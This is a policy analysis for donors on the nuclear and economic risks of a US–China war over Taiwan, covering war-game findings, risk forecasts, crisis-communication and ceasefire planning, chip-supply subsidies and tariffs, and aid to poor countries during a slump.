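Several feared triggers had little effect. Conventional strikes on the mainland did not lead any China team to seriously consider nuclear use, and neither did American attacks that sank a missile submarine or destroyed some nuclear warheads. The teams judged that they could still retaliate. America's larger arsenal did not deter them either, because the US could not destroy every Chinese missile. China teams both with and without low-yield weapons used nuclear weapons, though one team that lacked low-yield weapons said that having them might have made it consider nuclear use sooner.

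The gamble brought China a partial gain in three of seven games and a catastrophe in three. Even the "limited" strikes killed an estimated 80,000 to 350,000 civilians on Taiwan, and the three wars that reached cities killed hundreds of millions. By contrast, five of the seven games without destructive nuclear use ended with Chinese troops withdrawing under a ceasefire.

### Other exercises

CNAS ran two exercises in the summer of 2022. In one, the China team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland (CNAS 2023), a reaction that CSIS and MIT did not see. Both China teams also made nuclear threats at the start of the war to keep the US out.

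A later CNAS project and an exercise by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, examined what happens after nuclear weapons are used. The organisers wrote nuclear use into both scenarios, so neither can show whether players would have started it. Heritage's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* nevertheless concluded that the American-led side would face more pressure to use nuclear weapons than China would. It also concluded that the two sides could stop short of a full-scale nuclear exchange, whereas three of the eight nuclear wars in the CSIS–MIT games escalated to that level.

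Heritage then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to simulate each scenario 100 times with different assumptions about alliances, leaders' appetite for risk and military strength. The instructions included material from the original exercise (Heritage Foundation, 2026). The runs can show how much the model's answer changes with the assumptions, but they are not 100 new pieces of evidence about Chinese or American leaders, because they all use the same model and the same account of the war.

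*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, draws on a much larger human sample, 580 players in a game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Confidence that they could hack their opponent's nuclear controls led players to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not lead players to strike first. The game wasn't about Taiwan, but it suggests that false confidence deserves as much attention as panic.

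### What 15 games can support

Like CSIS's conventional games, the 15 CSIS–MIT games were never meant to give probabilities. Even if they were a random sample of real wars, nuclear use in eight of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 75% for the chance of nuclear use, which is too wide to guide a budget. Real leaders would probably veto some of their commanders' requests. The rules also made most invasions fail after early success, which is the situation most likely to tempt Beijing to gamble.

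With so few games, the fact that something never happened is also weak evidence that it is unlikely. At least nine games allowed the US to strike mainland China. Even if it did so in all nine and China never responded with nuclear weapons, the chance of such a response could still be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). The CNAS exercise is one reason not to treat that chance as zero. Cancian's advice that the best nuclear reply is a limited strike on Chinese troops rests on a single game.

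The games are better evidence about motives. Different groups of players, under different targeting rules, kept asking what defeat would mean for the Communist Party and whether there was an acceptable way out. That makes a losing invasion a more convincing danger than an accidental hit on a missile. But non-Chinese players who have read the same Western theories may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among Chinese officials would be.

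### Forecasts of nuclear use

Numerical forecasts of nuclear use in a US–China war are scarce and hard to check. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that calibrating them would take many cases of nuclear use and near misses. It cites a reported US intelligence estimate from autumn 2022 that put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops before that happened, so no one can tell whether the estimate was good.

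The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 at about 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 1%. These estimates cover every possible conflict and do not assume a war over Taiwan.

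Spread over 21 years, a 5% risk is about 0.24% a year, and a 1% risk is about 0.05% a year. At ordinary levels of danger, a two-year delay to AI would add roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of risk, which is again a small effect.

### The war and the long aftermath

The danger would be highest during the crisis and the first weeks of fighting. In the war games, nearly all decisions to use nuclear weapons came between the second and sixth weeks. Donors would have no time to start new work, so only arrangements made beforehand would help.

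After the war, the yearly nuclear risk would fall, but it might stay above its prewar level for decades. China would probably rebuild its forces and, if it had lost, might expand its nuclear arsenal faster. If the US had abandoned Taiwan or accepted a bad settlement under nuclear threat, South Korea and Japan might want nuclear weapons. The US would then no longer be the only one weighing the risk of Chinese retaliation, and each new arsenal would add warnings that could be misread.

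Nuclear arms control is already weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The same month, the US accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, an accusation China called groundless. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty had recorded two small seismic events near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test, but could not determine their cause. After a war, such disputes would be harder to resolve, and governments might resume open testing.

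The aftermath of a war could add as much nuclear risk as the war itself. Experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.24% a year. If a war doubled that risk for 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe in that period would rise by nearly five percentage points. The doubling is an illustrative assumption. A war with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe itself would add about as much. If transformative AI would otherwise have ended the period of higher risk early, a two-year delay to AI would add about one percentage point, or 0.2 points using the superforecasters' figure. Nuclear work therefore gains value during the war because the risk is concentrated in a few weeks, and afterwards because a smaller risk lasts for years.

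### Measures that might lower the risk

**Crisis hotlines** let leaders explain a missile launch, correct a false report or offer terms. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that six measures, including a secure crisis-communications network, would together about halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They were judging measures that mostly do not exist yet, and experience with China is discouraging. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

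Governments pay for hotline equipment, which is cheap. Donors can fund research on whether the hotlines would survive an attack, and unofficial talks about why Beijing leaves calls unanswered. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, examined that question in *Call Me, Maybe?* (2023). The CSIS–MIT war games give an indirect reason to value such links. Teams could exchange ceasefire offers after every turn, and the organisers feared that without that channel every game could have ended in total nuclear war.

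**Restraint in targeting** would mean sparing the mainland, or at least the nuclear forces and command posts on it. The CSIS–MIT results weaken the case for sparing the whole mainland, and Cancian recommends that the US keep the option of striking it with conventional weapons. But the nuclear losses in the games were modest, and larger ones might have had a different effect. A narrower rule that spared the systems China needs to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one would probably put the US at less of a military disadvantage. It would also address misread warnings, which the games tested least. Armed forces write and pay for their own target plans, so donors can only fund the analysis that planners read. The government is the main customer even for that analysis. For example, *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* lists a US Defense Department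 grant as the project's funding, with foundation money helping to complete the report.

The games give most support to **planned ways to end a war**. A Chinese leader who can bring his troops home and call the invasion a completed punishment has less reason to escalate than one who expects them to be paraded as prisoners. Working out such terms takes time, because allies may object. During the Korean War, a dispute between Washington and Seoul over prisoners helped to prolong the fighting. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, lists four choices for a side whose opponent has used nuclear weapons: escalate, reduce the fighting without giving up its aims, concede the issue, or carry on as before. Officials who had thought through all four would be less likely to rush into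 escalation.

Critics may worry that a generous exit would encourage an invasion by making failure less harmful to the invader. Planners can partly address this by keeping the terms private until they are needed, and an offer to let a beaten army go home gives little reason to invade. Governments fund little public work on the subject, perhaps because planning a compromise looks like weakness, so a small grant could be useful here.

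**Arms talks** have a less direct effect. In the games, the number of American warheads did not influence whether China struck first, so limiting warheads might not prevent first use, but it could reduce the death toll. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, compares an American force able to strike 100 Chinese cities with one able to strike 200. The larger force could kill many millions more people, yet the difference may have no effect on deterrence. He also argues that an American build-up would take money from conventional forces and encourage China to build more.

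China held a first round of arms-control consultations with the US in November 2023 and notified the US of a long-range missile test in September 2024, but it has shown little interest in limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American one. It wants the US to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Foundations have long paid for meetings between retired officials and scholars from both countries, which can continue when the governments stop talking. Zhao notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about their own government's nuclear strategy, so the people who attend may have little to reveal and few leaders they can persuade.

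**Limits on AI in nuclear command** are meant to keep a faulty or manipulated system from triggering a launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, and it leaves room for AI in early warning, where a mistaken alert could mislead the human who decides. In the 580-player game, some players automated parts of nuclear command or delegated launch authority in advance because they worried about cyberattacks. Better protection for command systems might therefore reduce this risk as much as a ban would. Donors concerned about AI can fund technical standards and talks between specialists, but only governments can inspect the systems.

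**Preparation for the aftermath of nuclear use** covers stopping escalation after the first detonation, ending the war and keeping survivors alive. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* (2023) argues that donors have concentrated on preventing the first explosion and neglected what follows. The CSIS–MIT games support this, because the American reply to China's first strike determined whether a game ended in a ceasefire or in hundreds of millions of deaths. Some people object that planning for a limited nuclear war makes leaders more willing to fight one. That is a real concern for new weapons and targeting plans, but much less so for medical supplies, emergency communications or a draft ceasefire.

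### How much outside money can do

Philanthropists worldwide gave roughly $50 million a year to nuclear security at the start of the decade, according to figures Founders Pledge has used. This fell to around $30 million when the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest donor, left the field. The remaining donors include the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Ploughshares, Longview Philanthropy and a fund run by Founders Pledge. The US planned to spend $756 billion on its nuclear forces between 2023 and 2032, about 2,500 times as much per year as the $30 million from philanthropists.

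Sceptics conclude that presidents and generals decide these matters and that outside money changes little. Their argument is strongest for Beijing, where foreign foundations have few ways to reach decision-makers. Supporters reply that donors aim to have a workable idea ready when a government needs one, not to outspend governments. Their favourite example is the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, through which the US helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The programme followed research and meetings funded by the Carnegie Corporation. It is a good example, but people remember it because it succeeded, and decades of other grants had no comparable visible result.

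The disagreement is about how small a reduction in risk is still worth funding. Suppose there is a 10% chance over the next decade of a US–China war over Taiwan, and a 5% chance that such a war would kill 10 million people with nuclear weapons. Both probabilities are invented. The expected toll is then 50,000 deaths. A $1 million programme that lowered this toll by 1% would save 500 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each, compared with roughly $5,000 per life for the best global-health charities. If it lowered the toll by only 0.1%, it would cost $20,000 per life. No evidence can distinguish a 1% reduction from a 0.1% reduction.

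The calculation favours projects with a named user and a product that would still exist when a war began, such as ceasefire terms that American and Japanese officials had already rehearsed. General research on great-power tension, already a crowded field, is harder to justify. The calculation also leaves out the effects of a large nuclear war on future generations, which might be far greater than the 10 million deaths it counts. A donor who gives future generations great weight could accept the lower estimate of influence and still fund the work.

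## Economic resilience: evidence on preparing for a cut-off

Preparing for a cut-off can mean protecting the supply of chips, the essential services that rely on them, or people in poor countries who would suffer in a global slump. Governments and chipmakers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chip supply. Hospitals and power companies need few chips, but in a shortage they could lose out to richer buyers. Poor countries have the least money to prepare, so donors are more likely to make a difference there.

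### Why firms buy too little protection

US security officials have warned executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm in closed briefings that a blockade could cut off Taiwan's chip exports. According to Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, the big American technology companies largely kept their supply chains where they were for years. They may have thought a blockade unlikely. But even a firm that takes the risk seriously may have little reason to insure against it, because it pays the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to workers, suppliers and customers.

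The factory in the earlier example puts a $100 chip in each $10,000 machine. A reserve of 500 chips costs $50,000 to buy. If interest, storage and obsolescence come to 20% a year, the reserve costs $10,000 a year to hold. In a long cut-off, it would let the factory build 500 more machines.

Suppose the owner earns $1,000 on each machine, so the reserve is worth $500,000 to them in a cut-off. If the yearly risk of conflict is 5% and one conflict in three leads to a long cut-off, the chance of needing the reserve in a given year is about 1.7%. The owner's expected gain is about $8,300 a year, which is less than the cost of holding the chips. The reserve would also save $5 million in sales, an expected $83,000 or so a year, and most of that money would go to employees and suppliers. Some of them would find other work in a cut-off, so the benefit to society is smaller than that, but it could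 still be several times the cost of holding the chips.

Competition also discourages companies from preparing. If a company's rivals also depend on TSMC, a cut-off would not put it behind them, but being the only one to pay for a second supplier would do so in peacetime. The prospect of scarcity gives companies a reason to prepare, since a firm with spare chips could charge high prices. That incentive is weaker if owners expect the government to cap prices or seize their chips.

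### Stockpiles, old chips and rationing

Chatham House warns that chips are hard to stockpile. A government can store crude oil without knowing who will use it, but a car's microcontroller is useless in a hospital scanner. The companies that use the chips know best which ones to keep, so governments could pay them to hold larger reserves, much as Finland requires drug companies to keep emergency stocks of medicines.

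Stockpiling AI processors makes little sense, because developers want more chips than they can get, and a stored chip earns nothing while it becomes outdated. A developer that buys extra chips and installs them immediately gets the same protection, since they keep running after a cut-off.

It would be better to store spare parts. In the three-year cut-off worked through earlier, the strict estimate of the delay to AI was 2.7 years if no chips failed and 3.3 years if a fifth failed each year. A stock of power supplies, fans and network parts would not prevent every failure, but it could avoid some of that extra 0.6 years for much less than the price of new processors.

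Rationing would matter most for services that need few chips. Medical-device makers put their share of world chip demand at about 1%. If supply fell from 100 units to 40 and everyone took an equal cut, device makers would get 0.4 units instead of 1. Giving them the full unit would leave everyone else with 39 units instead of 39.6, a loss of 1.5%.

The US Defense Production Act already lets the government put chosen orders ahead of others, and the European Chips Act includes a similar power for declared crises. But neither law applies to fabs in Taiwan, and officials would also need to know who uses which chips. In September 2021, well into the last shortage, the US Commerce Department was still asking companies to report their stocks voluntarily.

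### Second suppliers and packaging

A few large buyers have begun to spread their orders. Jacobs reports that Tesla has become the first major customer of Samsung's new Texas fab, and that Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips. These arrangements are more useful than their present output suggests, because a company that has already adapted one design to another foundry's process has done some of the slowest work of switching.

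Packaging is a more urgent gap. Until someone outside Taiwan can package the AI dies made in Arizona, a second Arizona fab would add nothing to the supply of AI processors during a total blockade.

US policy has not consistently reflected this. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, found that only nine of the 49 factory projects the Commerce Department had funded involved assembly, testing or packaging. The department had also cancelled or paused the awards in its national packaging research programme. It accepted GAO's recommendation to draw up a plan for the programme.

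### What the subsidies have bought

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for American chip factories and their suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that about 59% of the awards made by January 2025 went to leading-edge logic. Companies also get a tax credit, now 35% of their investment, if they start building before 31 December 2026. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the direct funding it had awarded.

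It is hard to tell how much of the new capacity the subsidies caused. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant, reported in Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*, is 2.5% of the $265 billion the company now plans to invest in the US. Demand for AI chips and the threat of tariffs probably did more to prompt the later pledges. The subsidies affected timing, though not always as intended. The Congressional Research Service found that some companies had postponed projects while waiting for the money.

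The table compares the main programmes. The Japanese and Korean figures date from 2025.

| Programme | Public support | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act | $39 billion for factories, plus the tax credit | 22% of advanced logic output in 2030, up from 11% in 2021 |
| European Chips Act | Aims to raise €43 billion, public and private | About 12% of the world chip industry in 2030, up from 10% in 2022; the target is 20% |
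| Japan | Up to ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs; about ¥1.7 trillion for Rapidus | 3 nm chips from Kumamoto in 2028; 2 nm from Rapidus in 2027, if it succeeds |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won package, much of it loans | Mainly expands Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing industry |

The American forecast comes from TrendForce, as quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips*, and predates TSMC's latest expansion. Jacobs's figure is lower, about 10% of world output in 2030, because it covers chips of every kind. The European forecast comes from the European Commission, and the EU's Court of Auditors cited it in 2025 as evidence that the bloc would miss its target. Europe's best-known project, TSMC's €10 billion joint venture in Dresden, will make older types of chip for cars and industry, so it would soften a slump but not help AI developers.

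Kumamoto's second fab matters more for AI than the first. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that plans to make 3-nanometre chips there were on track. He also expected the second Arizona fab to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, which puts about 70% of its planned new plants in Taiwan.

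### The extra cost of a chip made abroad

TSMC gives only an indirect measure of the cost of manufacturing outside Taiwan. It expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in the next few years.

TSMC's margin is about 66%, so chips that sell for a dollar cost it 34 cents to make on average. Without the overseas fabs, they would cost about 32 cents. If those fabs made a tenth of the output (an invented share) and charged the same prices, each of their chips would cost about 60% more to make than one from Taiwan, because that tenth would account for all of the extra two cents. If they made a fifth, the gap would be about 30%. Part of the gap is the cost of starting up new plants, which should fall. Buyers of AI processors would hardly notice the difference, because the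 logic die is a small part of the price.

The extra cost of running overseas fabs, at two points of TSMC's margin, is about $4 billion a year, based on the $53 billion in revenue the company expects for the fourth quarter. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a year-long blockade would cost $5.9 trillion, so a 1.7% yearly chance of one means an expected loss of about $100 billion a year. Leaving subsidies aside, overseas fabs would therefore repay their extra running cost if they reduced that loss by around 4%. They could well do so once they no longer depend on Taiwan for packaging.

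### Tariffs and investment deals

Tariffs are meant to push buyers towards the safer supply they would otherwise neglect. In April 2025 Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, then suspended it for negotiations and exempted semiconductors from the interim 10% tariff. These tariffs later lost their legal basis. A 10% tariff on Taiwanese goods under a different law took effect on 24 July 2026. A Taiwanese research institute quoted in TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) expected it to have little effect on advanced chips.

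A separate 25% tariff on advanced AI processors has been in force since January 2026, but it exempts most of the major buyers. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* lists the exemptions, which include chips for US data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI. The tariff therefore gives the largest AI developers no reason to buy American chips. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reported in late August that a government review of the exemption, due on 1 July, had not appeared. A trade association for technology companies estimated that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year, though its members include some of the largest owners of data centres.

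The threat of wider tariffs has probably had more effect than the tariff itself. In a deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the US, and Taiwan promised at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees (Okun, *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, 2026). In July TSMC added $100 billion to its earlier pledge of $165 billion. *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) puts the total at 12 facilities, including packaging plants, fewer than the 16 in the report that HotHardware relayed. Trump was due to attend the groundbreaking for a new plant on 4 December (PBS News, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*, 2026).

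The deal also lets a Taiwanese company building a US fab import chips free of the chip tariff, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times once it is complete, Supply Chain Dive reports. The completed fab's own output keeps the company's total duty-free supply at 2.5 times the fab's capacity, and 60% of that can still come from abroad. The deal rewards construction in Arizona, but a company can comply fully and remain dependent on Taiwan.

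### The trade-offs of moving production

More chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan would make the slump less severe, but it would also shorten the delay to AI. If a fifth of the normal flow of AI chips survived a three-year cut-off, instead of a hundredth, the method used earlier gives a delay of 2.5 years instead of 3.0, assuming progress is strictly proportional to compute. If half of progress comes from algorithms that the shortage does not affect, the delay is about 1.3 years instead of 1.5. Someone who thinks extra years would make AI safer might see the shorter delay as a drawback.

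A donor with that worry can support resilience that has little effect on frontier AI. Cars, machinery and medical equipment mostly use ordinary chips, and reserves of those would protect jobs without adding compute. The benefit of a delay caused by war is also doubtful, so a few months of delay is a weak reason to accept a deeper slump.

A second worry is that new fabs in Arizona would weaken the silicon shield by making it easier for Washington to abandon Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, instead fears that TSMC's investment could act as "a large bribe" that gives Americans a bigger stake in the company and draws them into a war. Both effects are possible, and no one has measured either.

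American dependence on Taiwanese chips will probably fall slowly until factories in Arizona can package their own dies in quantity. By then, Taiwan's government would need to give the US other reasons to help. Military cooperation and stocks of fuel would be more dependable than a monopoly that its customers are trying to end. Falling dependence would not necessarily hasten a war, because Beijing would have a reason to wait if it expected Washington to care less about Taiwan in ten years.

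### Food, fuel, medicine and money

A slump in rich countries can kill people in poor ones. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady of the World Bank estimated in 2009 that the global financial crisis would cause roughly 30,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa that year, mostly among poorer families. Chatham House compares the fall in world output from a blockade to the fall during that crisis. The comparison is rough, because a blockade would hurt electronics exporters most, but African countries would again lose export income.

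Southeast Asia has a more direct link because hundreds of thousands of its citizens live and work in Taiwan. A conflict would endanger them and cut off the money they send home. Their governments would need to plan evacuations and support for families that lost this income.

The immediate danger to food supplies might come from panic. When grain prices rose between 2006 and 2008, many governments restricted exports or cut import duties to protect their own consumers. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that these policies caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices and 30% of the rise in wheat prices. Filling reserves during a crisis can push prices up further, so poor countries should build them up beforehand. An agreement not to ban exports would cost little, though governments might break it under pressure.

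Releasing existing stocks can calm a market quickly. In May 2008 Peter Timmer and Tom Slayton, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, pointed out that Japan held a large reserve of imported rice it could not re-export without American consent. The US government dropped its objection, and prices fell before any of the rice had left Japan. New harvests also contributed to the fall.

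Fertiliser and medicines need different preparations. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 interrupted fertiliser supplies from the Gulf, and a war over Taiwan could do the same to exports from China. A fertiliser shortage reduces the next harvest, which leaves a few months to find other suppliers or import food. For medicines, the weak point is often the supply of ingredients. India supplies many poor countries with cheap generic drugs, but buys around 70% of its imported active ingredients from China. Health ministries could store the finished drugs that patients cannot safely stop taking, as long as they use the oldest stock first.

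Emergency finance has often come late and gone to the wrong places. In August 2021, well over a year into the pandemic, the International Monetary Fund distributed $650 billion in special drawing rights, its reserve asset, to members in proportion to their stakes in the Fund. Low-income countries received about $21 billion, or 3%.

There is better evidence for giving cash directly to households. When the pandemic began, the charity GiveDirectly was already paying a basic income in some Kenyan villages as part of an experiment. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients were 5 to 11 percentage points less likely to report recent hunger than people in comparison villages, where 68% did. In Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent households about $53 just before a flood peaked in 2020. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without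 eating than similar households that received nothing. Both programmes had identified their recipients before the emergency, and a donor could do the same before a slump.

### Where a donor could add something

Donors cannot noticeably increase the money going into fabs, and chip companies already lobby for subsidies. Research on gaps in chip packaging might help while the Commerce Department prepares the plan that GAO requested. Work on rules for rationing chips is a better opportunity, because every large industry will argue for its own share and few lobbyists will represent clinics in Malawi. A small team could identify the chips that hospitals, water systems and power grids cannot do without, and give governments a draft list before a crisis.

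For poor countries, a rough calculation gives a limit on how much to spend preparing for a Taiwan cut-off alone. If a long cut-off has a 1.7% chance each year and would cause 40,000 infant deaths, the expected toll is about 670 deaths a year. A plan that prevented a tenth of them would save 67 lives a year in expectation. At $5,000 per life, which is what the best global-health charities spend to save one, the plan would justify spending up to about $330,000 a year, including the expected cost of any payments.

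Global slumps also have other causes. If one as severe as the financial crisis comes every 15 years, the same plan would be worth about $1.3 million a year, four times as much, provided it worked whatever the cause. The figure counts only infants in one region, so the full value could be several times higher. This is a reason to prefer payment systems, medicine reserves and trade agreements that would work in any global slump over preparations that only a war over Taiwan would trigger.
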